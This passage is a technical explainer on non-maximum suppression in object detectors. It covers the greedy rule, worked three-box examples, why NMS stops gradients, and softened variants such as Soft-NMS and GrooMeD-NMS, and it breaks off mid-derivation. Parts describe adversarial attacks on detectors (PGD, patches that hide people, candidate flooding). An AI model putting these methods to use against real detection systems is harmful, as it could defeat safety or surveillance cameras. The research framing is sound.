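# Differentiable approximations to non-maximum suppression and their use in attacks on object detectors

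## How non-maximum suppression selects detections

An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and labels it, for example as a person, a car or a dog. Today's detectors are neural networks, and most of them output thousands of overlapping boxes, each with a score, rather than one box per object. A short piece of conventional code called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then picks the few boxes that reach the user. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats these steps with the remaining boxes.

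Standard NMS has no learnable parameters and makes only yes-or-no decisions. This causes problems for methods that use gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in a network's weights or input would change its output. Engineers need gradients to train a detector and its NMS as one system, and attackers use them to find small changes to an image that make a detector fail. One response is to approximate NMS with a smooth function. Another is to bypass it, for instance by computing a loss on the boxes before they reach NMS. The two approaches are easy to confuse, and telling them apart requires knowing exactly what NMS does.

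### What a detector outputs

Boxes that a detector predicts before NMS are called candidate boxes. YOLOv3, a popular detector from 2018, produces the same number of them for every image. *Daedalus*, a paper on attacking NMS (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019), explains that the network divides the image into grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells and predicts three boxes per cell, for a total of 3 × (169 + 676 + 2,704) = 10,647. *Overload*, a paper on slowing detectors down (Chen, Chen and colleagues), puts the maximum at 25,200 for YOLOv7 and 8,400 for YOLOv8.

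For each candidate, YOLOv3 computes a position and a size relative to a preset "anchor" box. Write $t_x$ and $t_w$ for two of the network's raw outputs, $c_x$ for the position of the grid cell and $p_w$ for the width of the anchor. The horizontal centre and the width of the candidate are then

$$b_x = c_x + \sigma(t_x), \qquad b_w = p_w\, e^{t_w},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vertical centre and the height follow the same pattern.

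The network also outputs an objectness value, which estimates whether the box contains an object, and a probability for each class. YOLOv3 multiplies the objectness by the largest class probability to get the confidence score. For example, a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a largest class probability of 0.8 for "dog" has a confidence score of 0.72.

Some detectors run NMS twice. Faster R-CNN, a "two-stage" design, first ranks its anchors and takes roughly the top 6,000. Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017) explain in *Improving Object Detection With One Line of Code* that NMS reduces these to "region proposals", which a second network scores and adjusts before NMS runs again.

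### Why one object draws many boxes

A detector scores each candidate independently. Two boxes a few pixels apart on the same dog contain almost the same pixels, so they get almost the same score. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (Hosang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) points out that this is expected, since any robust function should give similar outputs for similar inputs.

Training makes the effect stronger. The usual procedure counts a box as a correct example if it overlaps a real object enough, so every such box around the dog trains the network to give high scores in that area. The procedure doesn't reward the network for giving only one of them a high score. In two-stage detectors, the adjustment step adds to the overlap because it often moves several proposals onto the same region.

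On ordinary images, most of YOLOv3's 10,647 candidates have scores too close to zero to enter NMS. In one unaltered test image that Chen and colleagues used, 134 candidates scored high enough to enter, and NMS returned 9 boxes.

To remove duplicates, a program needs some way of judging that two boxes show the same thing. NMS relies on overlap alone. Its measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

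$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,Q) = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|} = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P| + |Q| - |P \cap Q|}.$$

The IoU is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes of the same size are offset horizontally by a third of their width, each covers two thirds of the other, but their IoU is only 0.5.

### The greedy rule, step by step

The standard algorithm is greedy NMS, so named because it always takes the best remaining box and never goes back on a choice. It runs as follows:

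1. Discard every candidate whose confidence score falls below a cutoff.
2. Sort the remaining candidates by score, highest first.
3. Move the top candidate to the output.
4. Compute its IoU with each candidate still in the list, and delete those whose IoU reaches the NMS threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty.
6. If the output is longer than some maximum, keep only the highest-scoring boxes.

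The settings vary widely. Ultralytics, a company that publishes YOLO software, sets the default cutoff in step 1 at 0.25 and the maximum in step 6 at 300 boxes. *GTR* (2026), a paper on efficient vision networks, benchmarks several YOLO models with the same maximum, a cutoff of 0.001 and an NMS threshold of 0.7. Bodla and colleagues used detectors whose default NMS threshold was 0.3. Implementations also differ when a box's IoU exactly equals the NMS threshold. Wang and colleagues delete the box, while the Ultralytics code keeps it.

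NMS normally treats each class separately, so a box around a rider does not delete a box around the horse. Ultralytics does this in a single run of NMS by first shifting every box by 7,680 pixels times its class index, so that boxes from different classes cannot overlap.

The greedy version is older than neural detectors. Bodla and colleagues trace the general idea to edge detection, almost fifty years before their paper. They credit Dalal and Triggs, who worked on detecting people in photographs, with showing that the greedy rule did better than the method then common for faces, which grouped overlapping boxes and averaged the coordinates within each group.

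### Three boxes

For example, three candidate boxes of the same class might each be 10 units wide and 10 units high, at the same vertical position in the image, with left edges at x = 0, 3 and 6.

| Box | Left edge | Confidence score | IoU with A | IoU with B | IoU with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1 |

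A and B share a strip 7 units wide, which has an area of 70. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 70 = 130, so their IoU is 70/130, or 0.54. B and C are the same distance apart, so they have the same IoU. A and C share an area of 40 and cover 160, so their IoU is 0.25.

With an NMS threshold of 0.5, box A goes to the output first because it has the highest score. NMS then deletes B, which overlaps A by 0.54, and keeps C, which overlaps A by only 0.25. C is now the highest-scoring box left in the list, so it goes to the output too.

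C survives because B was deleted first. B has a higher score than C and overlaps it by 0.54, enough to delete C if B had remained. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2015) remark in *A convnet for non-maximum suppression* that greedy NMS is, strictly speaking, misnamed, since it removes overlapping boxes without checking whether a box is a local maximum. Here it keeps C even though B, a close neighbour, scored higher.

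The order matters just as much. If B's score rises from 0.8 to 0.91 and nothing else changes, B comes first and deletes both A and C, so the output is B alone. With the original scores, changing the threshold can also change the result. Only A is kept at 0.2, and all three boxes are kept at 0.7.

A variant called fast NMS gives yet another result because it compares all pairs at once and deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one, even if the higher-scoring box is itself deleted. On the three boxes at a threshold of 0.5, A deletes B, B still deletes C, and only A remains. Ultralytics uses this version for rotated boxes.

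### What the rule costs to run

Chen and colleagues calculate that, for $n$ candidates, the filter takes time proportional to $n$ and the sort takes time proportional to $n \log n$. The comparisons take the most time. In the worst case, no two boxes overlap enough for the algorithm to delete one, so it has to compare all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. That is 8,911 pairs for 134 candidates and about 57 million for all 10,647.

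*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, likewise reports that running time grows roughly quadratically with the number of candidate boxes in the worst case. The actual time also depends on the confidence cutoff, whether the software processes classes separately, any cap on the number of boxes that enter, and how well the code uses parallel hardware. Suppression takes little time on ordinary images because few candidates pass the cutoff, but an attacker who can choose the image can exploit this growth.

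### Average precision

Duplicate detections can lower a detector's average precision (AP), the measure researchers usually use to judge it. To calculate AP for one class, a program goes through the detections from most to least confident and tries to match each one to a human-drawn box around a real object. The two boxes must overlap enough, often with an IoU of at least 0.5, and a match counts as a true positive. Each real object can have only one match, so a second detection of the same object counts as a false positive, however well its box fits.

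Two quantities follow from the count:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{number of real objects}}.$$

As the program works down the list, recall never falls, while precision can rise or fall. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect score is 1. Averaging AP over classes gives the mean average precision (mAP). Many papers also average over evaluation thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which rewards boxes that fit tightly. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) reports both this average and the AP at 0.5. The evaluation thresholds apply to the overlap between a detection and a real object, while the NMS threshold applies to the overlap between two detections.

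Suppose the image in the example contains two real objects that exactly fill boxes A and C, and suppose the evaluation threshold is 0.75. Without NMS the ranked list is A, B, C: a hit, a false positive and a hit. Precision is 1 for the first half of the recall range and 2/3 for the second half, so AP is about 0.83. NMS at 0.5 removes B and lifts AP to 1. (At an evaluation threshold of 0.5 the duplicate would have escaped punishment, since B overlaps the second object by 0.54 and would have counted as the hit on it.)

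Hosang and colleagues note that a false positive does not lower the score if its confidence is lower than that of every correct detection. A very low cutoff, such as the 0.001 in *GTR*, is therefore sensible for a benchmark, because the extra boxes may find another object and otherwise do little harm to the score. Deployed software uses a higher cutoff because a car or a camera has to act on each box it receives.

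### The threshold's dilemma in crowds

Hosang and colleagues give two conditions for greedy NMS to work well. The suppression must be wide enough to remove every high-scoring duplicate detection of an object, and narrow enough to keep the high-scoring boxes of the next object. A low threshold meets both conditions when objects are far apart, but there may be no threshold that does when they are close together.

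Of the three boxes, A and B have an IoU of 0.54, so NMS deletes B at a threshold of 0.5. This is right if both boxes are on one person, but if they are on two people, one partly behind the other, NMS removes a correct detection. NMS cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the IoU to decide whether boxes belong together.

*NMS by Representative Region* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2020) measures how many correct detections NMS removes in crowded scenes. It uses CrowdHuman, a collection of images of dense crowds, with 99,481 people in its validation set. The researchers simulated a perfect detector by giving each person one exactly correct box with a score of 1, then ran NMS on the boxes. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, NMS kept only 90,232 boxes, a loss of more than 9%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cut the loss to about 1%.

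Real detectors make duplicates, though, and a threshold of 0.7 lets many of them through. When Huang and colleagues ran a trained Faster R-CNN at this setting, it left about 50,000 surplus boxes with scores above 0.5. (The paper gives the total as "about 15,000", presumably a misprint for 150,000, since only the larger number leaves a surplus of 50,000.) The true surplus is probably larger, because 50,000 is the surplus only if the detector found everybody.

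On less extreme images the threshold matters less, but raising it can still improve detection of heavily occluded pedestrians while worsening the overall result. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), a survey, compares thresholds on the CityPersons street scenes by miss rate, for which lower is better. For heavily occluded pedestrians, the miss rate fell from 45.46% at a threshold of 0.4 to 44.52% at 0.5 and 44.01% at 0.6. For all pedestrians together, it was lowest at 0.5, at 38.17%, and rose to 39.05% at 0.6.

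Non-maximum suppression can also fail when there is only one object. Bodla and colleagues describe a case where the highest-scoring box fits poorly and a slightly lower-scoring neighbour fits well. A low threshold deletes the good box, so the object counts as missed under a strict evaluation. A high threshold keeps the good box but adds more false positives than true positives, because a detector produces far more boxes than there are objects.

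The right threshold depends on how crowded each part of the image is, as *NOH-NMS* (2020) argues for pedestrians, so a single threshold for the whole image is a compromise. Huang and colleagues kept the greedy rule, but their detector predicts a second box around the visible part of each person, and NMS measures the overlap of those boxes instead. In one of their illustrations, two people have an IoU of 0.63 for their full bodies and 0.18 for their visible parts. With the same detector, the change raised recall on CrowdHuman from 88.61% to 93.33% and AP from 85.60% to 89.29%, so a considerable share of the errors had come from NMS and not from the network. Soft-NMS lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, and NMS-free detectors such as YOLOv10 learn to give one box per object.

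### Adversarial perturbations and projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for images altered this way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed the pixels of correctly classified images as little as they could while still making the network misclassify them. In one set, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich, although a person could hardly see any difference.

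Such changes are unlike random noise. In the same paper's tests on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left about half of the digits correctly classified, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these perturbations as small but intentionally worst-case.

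An attacker needs information about the model to find the worst case efficiently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The methods here rely mainly on the attacker knowing the weights and being able to compute gradients with respect to the input. Few real attackers have that much access, but researchers study the white-box case because it shows how well a system withstands the strongest attacker.

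Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way of using this access. Start with an image $x$ and choose a loss $L$ that is large when the attack succeeds. Then limit the perturbation, most often by requiring that no pixel change by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

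Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y$ is the correct answer and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range. With a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can rise to 0.53 in three steps, and the projection keeps it there if the next step would raise it further.

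PGD extends a method by Goodfellow and colleagues that takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses were nearly the same. From this they conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from image classifiers, which give one answer per image.

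Detectors offer an attacker more targets. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks that make objects vanish, attacks that produce boxes where there is no object (phantom boxes), attacks that change an object's class and attacks that increase the running time. The many candidates also make some of these attacks harder. Suppose an attacker wants to hide whatever lies under the three boxes and lowers A's score to zero. NMS then starts with B, outputs it in place of A and deletes C, so the attacker has to deal with every candidate that could replace A.

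The loss must also respond to small changes in the image, because PGD uses only the gradient to compute each step. If a slight change to a pixel leaves the loss unchanged, the derivative for that pixel is zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its derivative, which is also zero here, so the pixel's value stays the same.

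## Where the gradient stops

Greedy NMS does not change the boxes it keeps. In the three-box example, box A has a confidence score of 0.9 and four coordinates, and NMS outputs the same five numbers. If a small change to the image raises A's score by 0.01 before NMS, its output score also rises by 0.01. Gradients therefore pass through NMS for every box it keeps, but they carry no information about the choice of boxes, which engineers and attackers usually want to influence.

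### Values and decisions

Write $s_i$ for the score of box $i$ before NMS and $r_i$ for its score afterwards, with $r_i = 0$ for a deleted box. Then $r_i = k_i s_i$, where $k_i$ is 1 if NMS keeps the box and 0 if it deletes it. The product rule gives the effect of any score $s_j$ on the output:

$$\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial s_j} = k_i\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial s_j} + s_i\,\frac{\partial k_i}{\partial s_j}.$$

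The first term is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same box and NMS keeps it, and 0 otherwise. The second term would show how a change in one box's score affects whether NMS keeps another. It is zero almost everywhere, because $k_i$ can only be 0 or 1 and a small enough change in score almost never switches it. Where $k_i$ does switch, the derivative is undefined. For the three boxes, the outputs for A and C each have a nonzero derivative only with respect to their own score. The derivative of every output with respect to B's score is zero, even though NMS would delete both other boxes if B scored above 0.9.

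The function $k_i$ is piecewise constant, meaning that it consists of flat stretches with jumps between them. The confidence cutoff is too. With a cutoff of 0.25, C is in the output at a score of 0.26 but not at 0.24.

Sorting passes useful gradients through the sorted values but not through the ranks. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (2020) shows that the sorted values are piecewise linear, so they have useful derivatives almost everywhere, while the ranks are piecewise constant. If box A's score falls from 0.9 to 0.81, the sorted list changes from 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 to 0.81, 0.8, 0.6, but A still ranks first. NMS uses the ranks to determine which box can delete the others.

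The overlap test also starts from a smooth quantity. For two of the example's boxes offset by $d$ units, the IoU is $(10-d)/(10+d)$. At $d = 3$ its derivative is about −0.12, so moving B slightly to the right lowers its overlap with A. NMS then uses only whether the IoU exceeds 0.5. If B's left edge moves from 3 to 3.4, its IoU with A drops to 0.49, so NMS keeps B and deletes C because of its overlap with B. The output changes from A and C to A and B. The derivative of the output with respect to B's position is zero until B crosses the threshold.

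The same division appears in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library. Its *tf.raw_ops.NonMaxSuppression* operation returns integers giving the positions of the kept boxes in the input. A separate operation looks up the coordinates, and gradients pass through that lookup. The source code registers NMS itself as not differentiable (TensorFlow, 2015). According to the documentation for *tf.no_gradient*, operations registered this way propagate zeros, and the label is only for operations with no well-defined gradient. (If a gradient exists but nobody has written the code for it, the software should raise an error instead.) A programmer can therefore put a loss after NMS, get no error message, and train a network that learns nothing about which boxes to keep.

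### Lowering one score

Suppose someone wants to reduce the total score of the output boxes and starts by lowering A's score. The NMS threshold is 0.5, and B and C keep their scores of 0.8 and 0.6.

| A's score | Output | Total score | Derivative for A | Derivative for B | Derivative for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | A, C | 1.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.81 | A, C | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.79 | B | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

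Lowering A's score from 0.90 to 0.81 reduces the total by 0.09, exactly as the derivative predicts. Lowering it by another 0.02 reduces the total by 0.61, because B now comes first and deletes both A and C. The derivatives are the same at 0.81 as at 0.90, so they can't be used to anticipate this drop.

At exactly 0.80, A and B tie and the derivative is undefined. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *nms*, the equivalent function in another common library, a CPU and a GPU may select different boxes when overlapping boxes have exactly the same score.

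C disappeared although neither its score nor its position changed. In *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision*, Henderson and Ferrari (2016) point out that changing one score can affect many other boxes in a cascade. They add that mAP compounds the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores and is itself piecewise constant. A loss that computes mAP after NMS therefore has zero gradient even for the boxes that survive.

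### Training before NMS, judging after it

Ordinary training avoids the problem by leaving NMS out. The loss covers the candidate boxes. NMS runs only at inference, when the trained detector is in use, and researchers measure AP on the boxes it returns. *GrooMeD-NMS* (Kumar, Brazil and Liu, 2021) describes this as a mismatch between training and inference.

Suppose the image contains one real object, which exactly fills box B, and that A and C each have an IoU of 0.54 with it. If training counts any box with an IoU above 0.5 as a positive match, it pushes up all three scores, and the classification loss doesn't require B to score higher than A. With the scores in the example, NMS keeps A and C and deletes B. The AP at an evaluation threshold of 0.75 is then 0, even though the network located the object exactly.

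This happens often in real detectors. In *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2018) trained a standard detector on the COCO dataset and compared each candidate box's score with its IoU with the real object. Among candidates whose IoU was above 0.5, the correlation between score and IoU was only 0.217. NMS deleted more than half of the boxes whose IoU was above 0.9. They counted only the best box for each object, so the deleted boxes were not just duplicates.

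Marking the winning box as a wrong example doesn't always solve this. *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014) describes a person detector in which a smaller, badly fitting box outscores the box around the whole person, so suppression removes the correct box. In other images, a box like the smaller one is the right answer for someone who is partly hidden, so training can't treat all such boxes as errors. The error depends on which box scores higher in the same image, and a loss that treats each box separately doesn't measure that.

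Putting the loss after NMS and using the gradients of the surviving boxes would only partly solve the problem. Max-pooling layers work in a similar way: they output the largest of several numbers and pass the gradient back only to that number. Henderson and Ferrari considered this approach for NMS and rejected it because it loses valuable information. If NMS has deleted every box that fits an object, the gradient should raise the scores of those boxes or lower the scores of the boxes that suppressed them. In the example, a loss on the output could lower A's score as a false positive or move A's edges towards the object, but it could not raise B's score.

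The mismatch's effect on accuracy is less clear. When Henderson and Ferrari included NMS and mAP in training, using an estimated gradient, their detector did about as well as one trained in the usual way, but no better. Kumar and colleagues, who worked on three-dimensional boxes, acknowledge that earlier attempts to train with NMS brought less visible gains for two-dimensional boxes. They found that scores match box quality even less well in three dimensions. Jiang and colleagues addressed the mismatch without needing a gradient through NMS. They trained an extra part of the network to predict each box's IoU with the real object, which raised the correlation to 0.617, and had NMS sort the boxes by that prediction instead of by the confidence score.

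### The runner-up problem

An attacker who places a loss on the final list also gets no direct gradient for suppressed boxes. Suppose the three boxes all cover one person, and the attacker uses PGD to lower the total score of the output. The first steps lower the scores of A and C, but B gets no gradient of its own. Once A's score falls below 0.8, B replaces it in the output. The next steps lower B's score until A ranks above it again, so the two boxes can keep alternating while the person stays detected.

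Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) argue in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because hundreds or thousands of candidates can overlap one object, and each could replace one that the attack removes. Attacks on two-stage detectors face a similar difficulty at the first stage. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) notes that if an attack alters only some of the region proposals, the detector may pick a new set at the next iteration and still give the correct result.

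The runner-up problem slows such an attack but doesn't prevent it. A and B share many pixels, so a change to the image that lowers A's score will often lower B's too. Greedy NMS also never deletes the highest-scoring box of a class, so the top score in the final list is the top score among all the candidates. An attacker who keeps lowering the score of the current top box is therefore lowering the maximum over all candidates, and the object disappears once that maximum falls below the confidence cutoff.

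Several early attacks with adversarial patches, printed patterns placed on or near an object, targeted the top box. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) reports that the top box kept changing during optimisation, which made the attack unstable because it was also searching for the best region for the patch to cover. Giving equal weight to every box that detected the object didn't work well either, since most of those boxes fitted poorly and led the search to worse positions.

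A loss on the final list of detections is much less useful for creating phantom boxes. A candidate with a score of 0.1 never enters NMS, so it does not affect the output and its gradient is zero. If the detector finds nothing in the starting image, the list is empty and PGD has no gradient to follow.

### Does NMS block attacks?

Papers often state the problem in general terms. *Differentiable NMS via Sinkhorn Matching for End-to-End Fabric Defect Detection* (2025), for example, describes NMS as breaking "gradient flow during backpropagation", the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards from the loss. An attacker who can read the candidate boxes can still use gradients, because everything between the pixels and the candidates is an ordinary differentiable network. NMS does protect a detector from gradient-based attacks that use a naive loss on the output list, with the exceptions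 above.

Cao and Johnson (2021) explain in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* that the confidence cutoff and NMS block the gradient from the final list of detections to the image. This affected them because they wanted to optimise an image's pixels so that a detector would find a chosen arrangement of objects. Their aim was to see which features the detector relies on, not to attack it.

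One method avoids differentiating through NMS by giving the network's raw outputs their own targets. For each desired object, it finds the candidate with the highest IoU and assigns it the desired class and position. Any other candidate that would survive NMS gets the target "background", and the rest are left as they are. The method then changes the image by one gradient step towards these targets, works out new targets, and repeats this 1,000 times. In a test with four detectors and 1,000 object arrangements, each detector found the intended boxes in the images generated using that detector with an AP between 91.6% and 95.3%.

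Attackers can use the same access. Wu and colleagues trained a patch to lower the scores of all the candidates, which cut YOLOv2's AP on people from 63.6% to 10.7%. A plain grey patch cut it only to 48.0%, so most of the drop came from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of the person. Other attacks exploit NMS itself by flooding it with candidates. The survey by Gu and colleagues covers several of these, including *Overload* and *Phantom Sponges*.

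Reading the candidates can take some programming. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *TrackFlood* that the standard interfaces for recent detectors either return only finished detections or cut the link that gradients need. They had access to the model, so they reran its last part with the link intact or read the scores from an earlier layer. These detectors had no NMS, so the obstacle came from how the software was packaged, and a white-box attacker can work around it.

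### Four ways round

Researchers have dealt with the missing gradient in four ways. They approximate NMS by softening its rule or by estimating a gradient for the exact rule, and they bypass it by computing the loss before NMS or by removing NMS from the detector.

Softening the rule means replacing its yes-or-no decisions with a relaxation, which is a continuous function that gradients can pass through. If NMS multiplied B's score by one minus its overlap with A, B would end up with a score of about 0.37 instead of being removed, and raising its original score would raise its final score. GrooMeD-NMS uses a softened rule of this general kind. The gradient is correct for the softened rule, which may behave differently from the exact one.

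Estimating a gradient leaves the exact rule in place and changes only the backward calculation. Henderson and Ferrari look for the smallest change in a score that would alter the final result. When the object exactly fills B, raising B's score by just over 0.1 makes the AP jump from 0 to 1. Dividing that jump by the change in score gives a slope to use where the true derivative is zero. Attackers use a related technique, backward-pass substitution, against defences that only hide gradients.

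A pre-NMS loss gives every candidate a gradient, including B. Ordinary detector training already uses such a loss, so NMS does not prevent it. But the loss can improve while the final list stays the same. An attack may lower a thousand scores and still fail because one candidate remains above the cutoff, so researchers have to run the complete detector to check whether the attack worked.

Removing NMS requires a detector that gives only one high score per object. In *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2021) call NMS the last non-differentiable component in the pipeline, and they train detectors to do without it by counting just one candidate per object as correct. Such a detector has no overlap test, but its users still need a confidence cutoff to decide which boxes to act on. The number of boxes above that cutoff is piecewise constant too, so an attacker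 who wants to increase that number still needs a smooth substitute for it.

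## Softening the suppression rule

The best-known early method for softening NMS was meant to stop it from deleting correct detections of objects that stand close together, and had nothing to do with gradients.

### Soft-NMS

Bodla and colleagues created Soft-NMS by changing one line of the greedy algorithm so that it lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting the boxes. The algorithm then uses the lowered scores to pick each later box. A box's final score is its rescore.

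How far a score drops depends on $o$, the IoU between the box and the one just selected. Bodla and colleagues tried two formulas. The linear one leaves a box alone if $o$ is below the NMS threshold $N_t$, and otherwise applies

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i\,(1 - o).$$

The Gaussian one has no threshold and applies to every remaining box, with $\sigma$ setting how quickly the penalty grows:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i\, e^{-o^2/\sigma}.$$

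In the earlier example, boxes A, B and C have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the NMS threshold is 0.5. A has the highest score, so it is selected first. B overlaps A by 0.54, so linear decay cuts B's score from 0.80 to 0.37. C overlaps A by only 0.25 and stays at 0.60. C now scores higher than B, so it is selected next and lowers B's score again, to 0.17. The final list is A at 0.90, C at 0.60 and B at 0.17, whereas greedy NMS would have returned only A and C. Keeping B at a low score does little harm if it is a duplicate, and it preserves the detection if B is a second person.

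The linear formula still has a jump at the threshold. With the threshold of 0.3 that Bodla and colleagues used, a box with a score of 0.80 keeps that score at an IoU of 0.29 but drops to 0.56 at an IoU of 0.30. They added the Gaussian formula because this jump can change the ranking abruptly. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the Gaussian formula gives new scores of 0.90 for A, 0.53 for C and 0.25 for B. Small penalties can also add up. In one of their street photographs, a wide false box stretched across several people and overlapped each only slightly, but the repeated reductions pushed its score below the cutoff for display.

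The change improved accuracy without retraining. On COCO, Gaussian decay raised the AP of the two-stage detector R-FCN from 31.1% to 32.4%, and that of Faster R-CNN from 24.4% to 25.5%. Linear decay did almost as well, at 32.2% and 25.5%, so the jump at the threshold did little harm. With R-FCN, the gains were largest for herd animals such as zebras and sheep, at 3 to 6 points, and small for objects like toasters that seldom appear in groups. This pattern is consistent with the benefit coming from objects that greedy NMS deletes in crowds. For two one-stage detectors, SSD and YOLOv2, linear decay gained only 0.5 points.

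### What Soft-NMS leaves discrete

Bodla and colleagues note that Soft-NMS is still a greedy algorithm. It picks one box at a time, and a small change in score can change the order. If A's score falls from 0.81 to 0.79 while B's stays at 0.80, B is picked first and lowers the scores of both its neighbours. With linear decay, A's final score drops from 0.81 to 0.36 and C's from 0.60 to 0.28. Gaussian decay has the same problem because it smooths only the penalty, not the choice of which box goes first.

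They applied Soft-NMS only at inference, to detectors that were already trained, so they had no need for its derivatives. Those derivatives would be of limited use anyway. As long as the order stays the same, B's rescore is

$$r_B = s_B\,(1 - o_{AB})(1 - o_{BC}).$$

It depends on B's own score and on the two overlaps, but A's score doesn't appear. A gradient through Soft-NMS would show that B does better if it moves away from A. It would not show that B does better if A becomes less confident, which is the information a network needs when the wrong box is winning. (Attacks also work against Soft-NMS, but the main one gets boxes past it by shrinking them so that they overlap less.)

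### GrooMeD-NMS

Kumar and colleagues wanted a version of NMS that could run during training, so the network could learn which box should have been kept. Other researchers, including Hosang and colleagues, had trained separate neural networks to perform NMS. Kumar and colleagues looked for a single formula instead, and called the result GrooMeD-NMS, for "Grouped Mathematically Differentiable NMS".

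The derivation starts by sorting the boxes from highest to lowest score. Let $p$ be the pruning function, which turns an IoU into an amount of suppression from 0 to 1. The rescore of box $i$ is then

$$r_i = s_i \prod_{j\ \text{kept},\; j<i} \bigl(1 - p(o_{ij})\bigr).$$

For greedy NMS, $p$ is 1 at or above the NMS threshold and 0 below it, so a single kept neighbour with too much overlap makes the whole product zero. With a softer $p$, the formula describes Soft-NMS, except that the order is fixed at the start.

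The product covers only the boxes that NMS has kept, and whether a box is kept is itself a yes-or-no decision. Kumar and colleagues therefore include every higher-ranked box and weight it by its own rescore:

$$r_i = s_i \prod_{j<i} \bigl(1 - p(o_{ij})\, r_j\bigr).$$

A box that has been almost completely suppressed has an $r_j$ near zero and barely affects the boxes below it. This step also makes the formula depend on the other boxes' scores, which do not appear in the Soft-NMS formula.

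Two simplifications follow. Multiplying out the product gives 1, minus a sum of single terms $p(o_{ij})r_j$, plus terms that contain two or more of them. The first simplification drops those higher-order terms, which leaves $s_i\,(1 - \sum_j p(o_{ij})r_j)$. The second drops the factor $s_i$ in front of the sum. As the result can now be negative, Kumar and colleagues add a lower limit of zero:

$$r_i \approx \max\Bigl(s_i - \sum_{j<i} p(o_{ij})\, r_j,\; 0\Bigr).$$

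The simplest softened pruning function is linear, with $p(o) = o$. The table gives the rescores of B and C after each step with this function. A keeps its score of 0.90 because nothing ranks above it.

| Formula | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Product over all higher-ranked boxes | 0.412 | 0.362 |
| Higher-order terms dropped | 0.412 | 0.332 |
| Factor $s_i$ dropped | 0.315 | 0.205 |

Dropping the factor $s_i$ changes the scores most. It makes the penalty independent of a box's own score, so a weak box loses a larger share of its score than a strong one. Kumar and colleagues accept this because the new score still cannot exceed the original, which NMS requires.

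With the old yes-or-no pruning function, the last formula reproduces greedy NMS exactly. A kept box scores at least as high as every box ranked below it, so subtracting its score from theirs gives zero or less, which the lower limit raises to zero. A deleted box has a rescore of zero, so it subtracts nothing from other boxes' scores. In the three-box example, B becomes $\max(0.8 - 0.9, 0) = 0$ and C stays at 0.6.

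### Removing the recursion

The formula is still recursive, since C's rescore depends on B's and B's depends on A's. To calculate all of them together, Kumar and colleagues put the values of $p(o_{ij})$ into a matrix $\mathbf{P}$. Only the entries below the diagonal are nonzero, because a box can suppress only those ranked below it. With linear pruning, the example gives

$$\mathbf{P} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.54 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.54 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

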